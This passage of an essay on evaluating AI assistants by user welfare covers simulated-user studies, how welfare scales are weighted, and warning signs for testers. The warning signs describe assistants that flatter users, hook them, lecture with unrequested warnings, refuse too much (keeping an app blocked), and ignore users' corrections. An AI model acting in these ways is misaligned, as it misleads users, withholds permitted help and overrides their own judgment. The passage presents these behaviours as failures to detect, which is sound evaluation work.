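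Both studies are limited by their use of simulated users and model judges. Deng and colleagues found that their simulated users behaved as intended in about 96% of the conversations they audited, which shows that the simulated users followed their descriptions but not that they behaved like real people. GPT-6 Luna did most of the grading, and GPT models took the top four places for meeting needs. That ranking may be accurate, but models are known to favour their own output. Fonseca and colleagues relied on a single judge for these scores, and warn that a simulated person may seem calmer just because she echoes the adviser's language.

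Companies can run tests like these thousands of times before a release without upsetting real users, so they are a good way to find an assistant that talks too much or books things without asking. But a simulated caregiver has no actual sick relative, and nothing happens to them after the test, so neither study can show that anyone ended up better off.

### Whose idea of a good life the scale contains

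A welfare scale also depends on its designer's idea of what is good for people. In the study of the four advisers, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same because the average gave the three needs equal weight. Claude would lead about 4.3 to 4.2 if competence counted twice, and DeepSeek would lead about 4.2 to 4.0 if autonomy did. The transcripts can't show which weighting is right.

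The choice of scale can also determine whether a result is good news. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, though this benefit shrank over the weeks. A hedonist could count those better moods as a small gain, since warmth did no detectable harm to emotional health. Someone who accepts the same results but thinks friendship is good in itself, and that an AI can't provide it, would be more troubled by people's growing wish for AI companions.

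This objection is correct, but it applies to ratings as well. A company that judges its assistant by thumbs-up ratings has decided that momentary approval is what matters, and it should have to defend that decision too. With welfare scales, people can at least see what is being measured and argue about it.

A company can make its tests depend less on one idea of welfare by using several measures that people with different views would accept. For Ana's evenings, these might be her mood while she watches, her sleep, and whether she is glad a month later about how she spent her time. If a new version improves all three, it is an improvement under most theories of welfare. If it improves her mood but worsens her sleep, the company should publish both results instead of averaging them.

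### Warning signs

A preference-following assistant that flatters people will agree with them more often than sensible friends would. To check for this, testers can choose a quarrel in which nearly everyone would blame the same person, then describe it from each side in separate conversations. If the assistant tells both people they were right, it is probably flattering them. Testers can also object to a correct answer without giving a new reason and see whether the assistant retracts it. If Ana says she would rather not carry spare insulin and the assistant drops its advice at once, it has failed this test, and being without insulin could kill her. In a company's data, flattery may appear as ratings that improve after each round of training while accuracy and later outcomes don't.

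When an assistant hooks people, its ratings may fall while use rises. Ana might open it more often, enjoy each conversation less and still feel sorry when it ends. She might also regularly stay longer than she planned, try several times to cut down, or delete her account after months of heavy use. None of these signs proves that she is hooked, since she might also use a dull tax program more in April simply because she needs it. The company could find out more by inviting a random group of heavy users to stop using the assistant for two weeks. If they feel better than similar users who carried on, and don't miss anything useful, the heavy use probably wasn't doing them good.

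A welfare-tracking assistant that lectures is easier to spot, because its answers are long and contain advice that nobody requested. Users may ask it to skip the warnings, or they may stop mentioning anything personal. If Ana stops saying when she goes to bed, the assistant loses the evidence it needs to help her sleep. The company can test whether a warning is useful by measuring how often it changes what someone does. If 200 reminders about bedtime change two decisions, the company should probably drop them, but the same rate would easily justify reminders about insulin.

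Refusals can seem more successful than they are. If the assistant keeps the video app blocked, Ana will appear to watch less in its records, even if she has installed another app. The company should therefore look for users who get round a refusal, and for refusals that someone later reverses. It could also grant a random half of the low-stakes requests the assistant would have refused, then compare the two groups a few weeks later. If the people who got what they wanted slept as well as the others and were happier with their evenings, the assistant is refusing too much.

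When an assistant guesses wrongly about users' needs, they will often tell it so. One denial proves little, but a company can check many guesses together. If the assistant was 90% sure of each of 500 needs and users confirm only 300, it is probably overconfident. The errors may also be concentrated in one group, such as people who fast during Ramadan or who like to travel alone. The most serious sign of a problem is that corrections have no effect. If Ana explains at noon on three different days that her late evenings are worth it, and the assistant is no less sure that she is hooked, she has no way to correct it.
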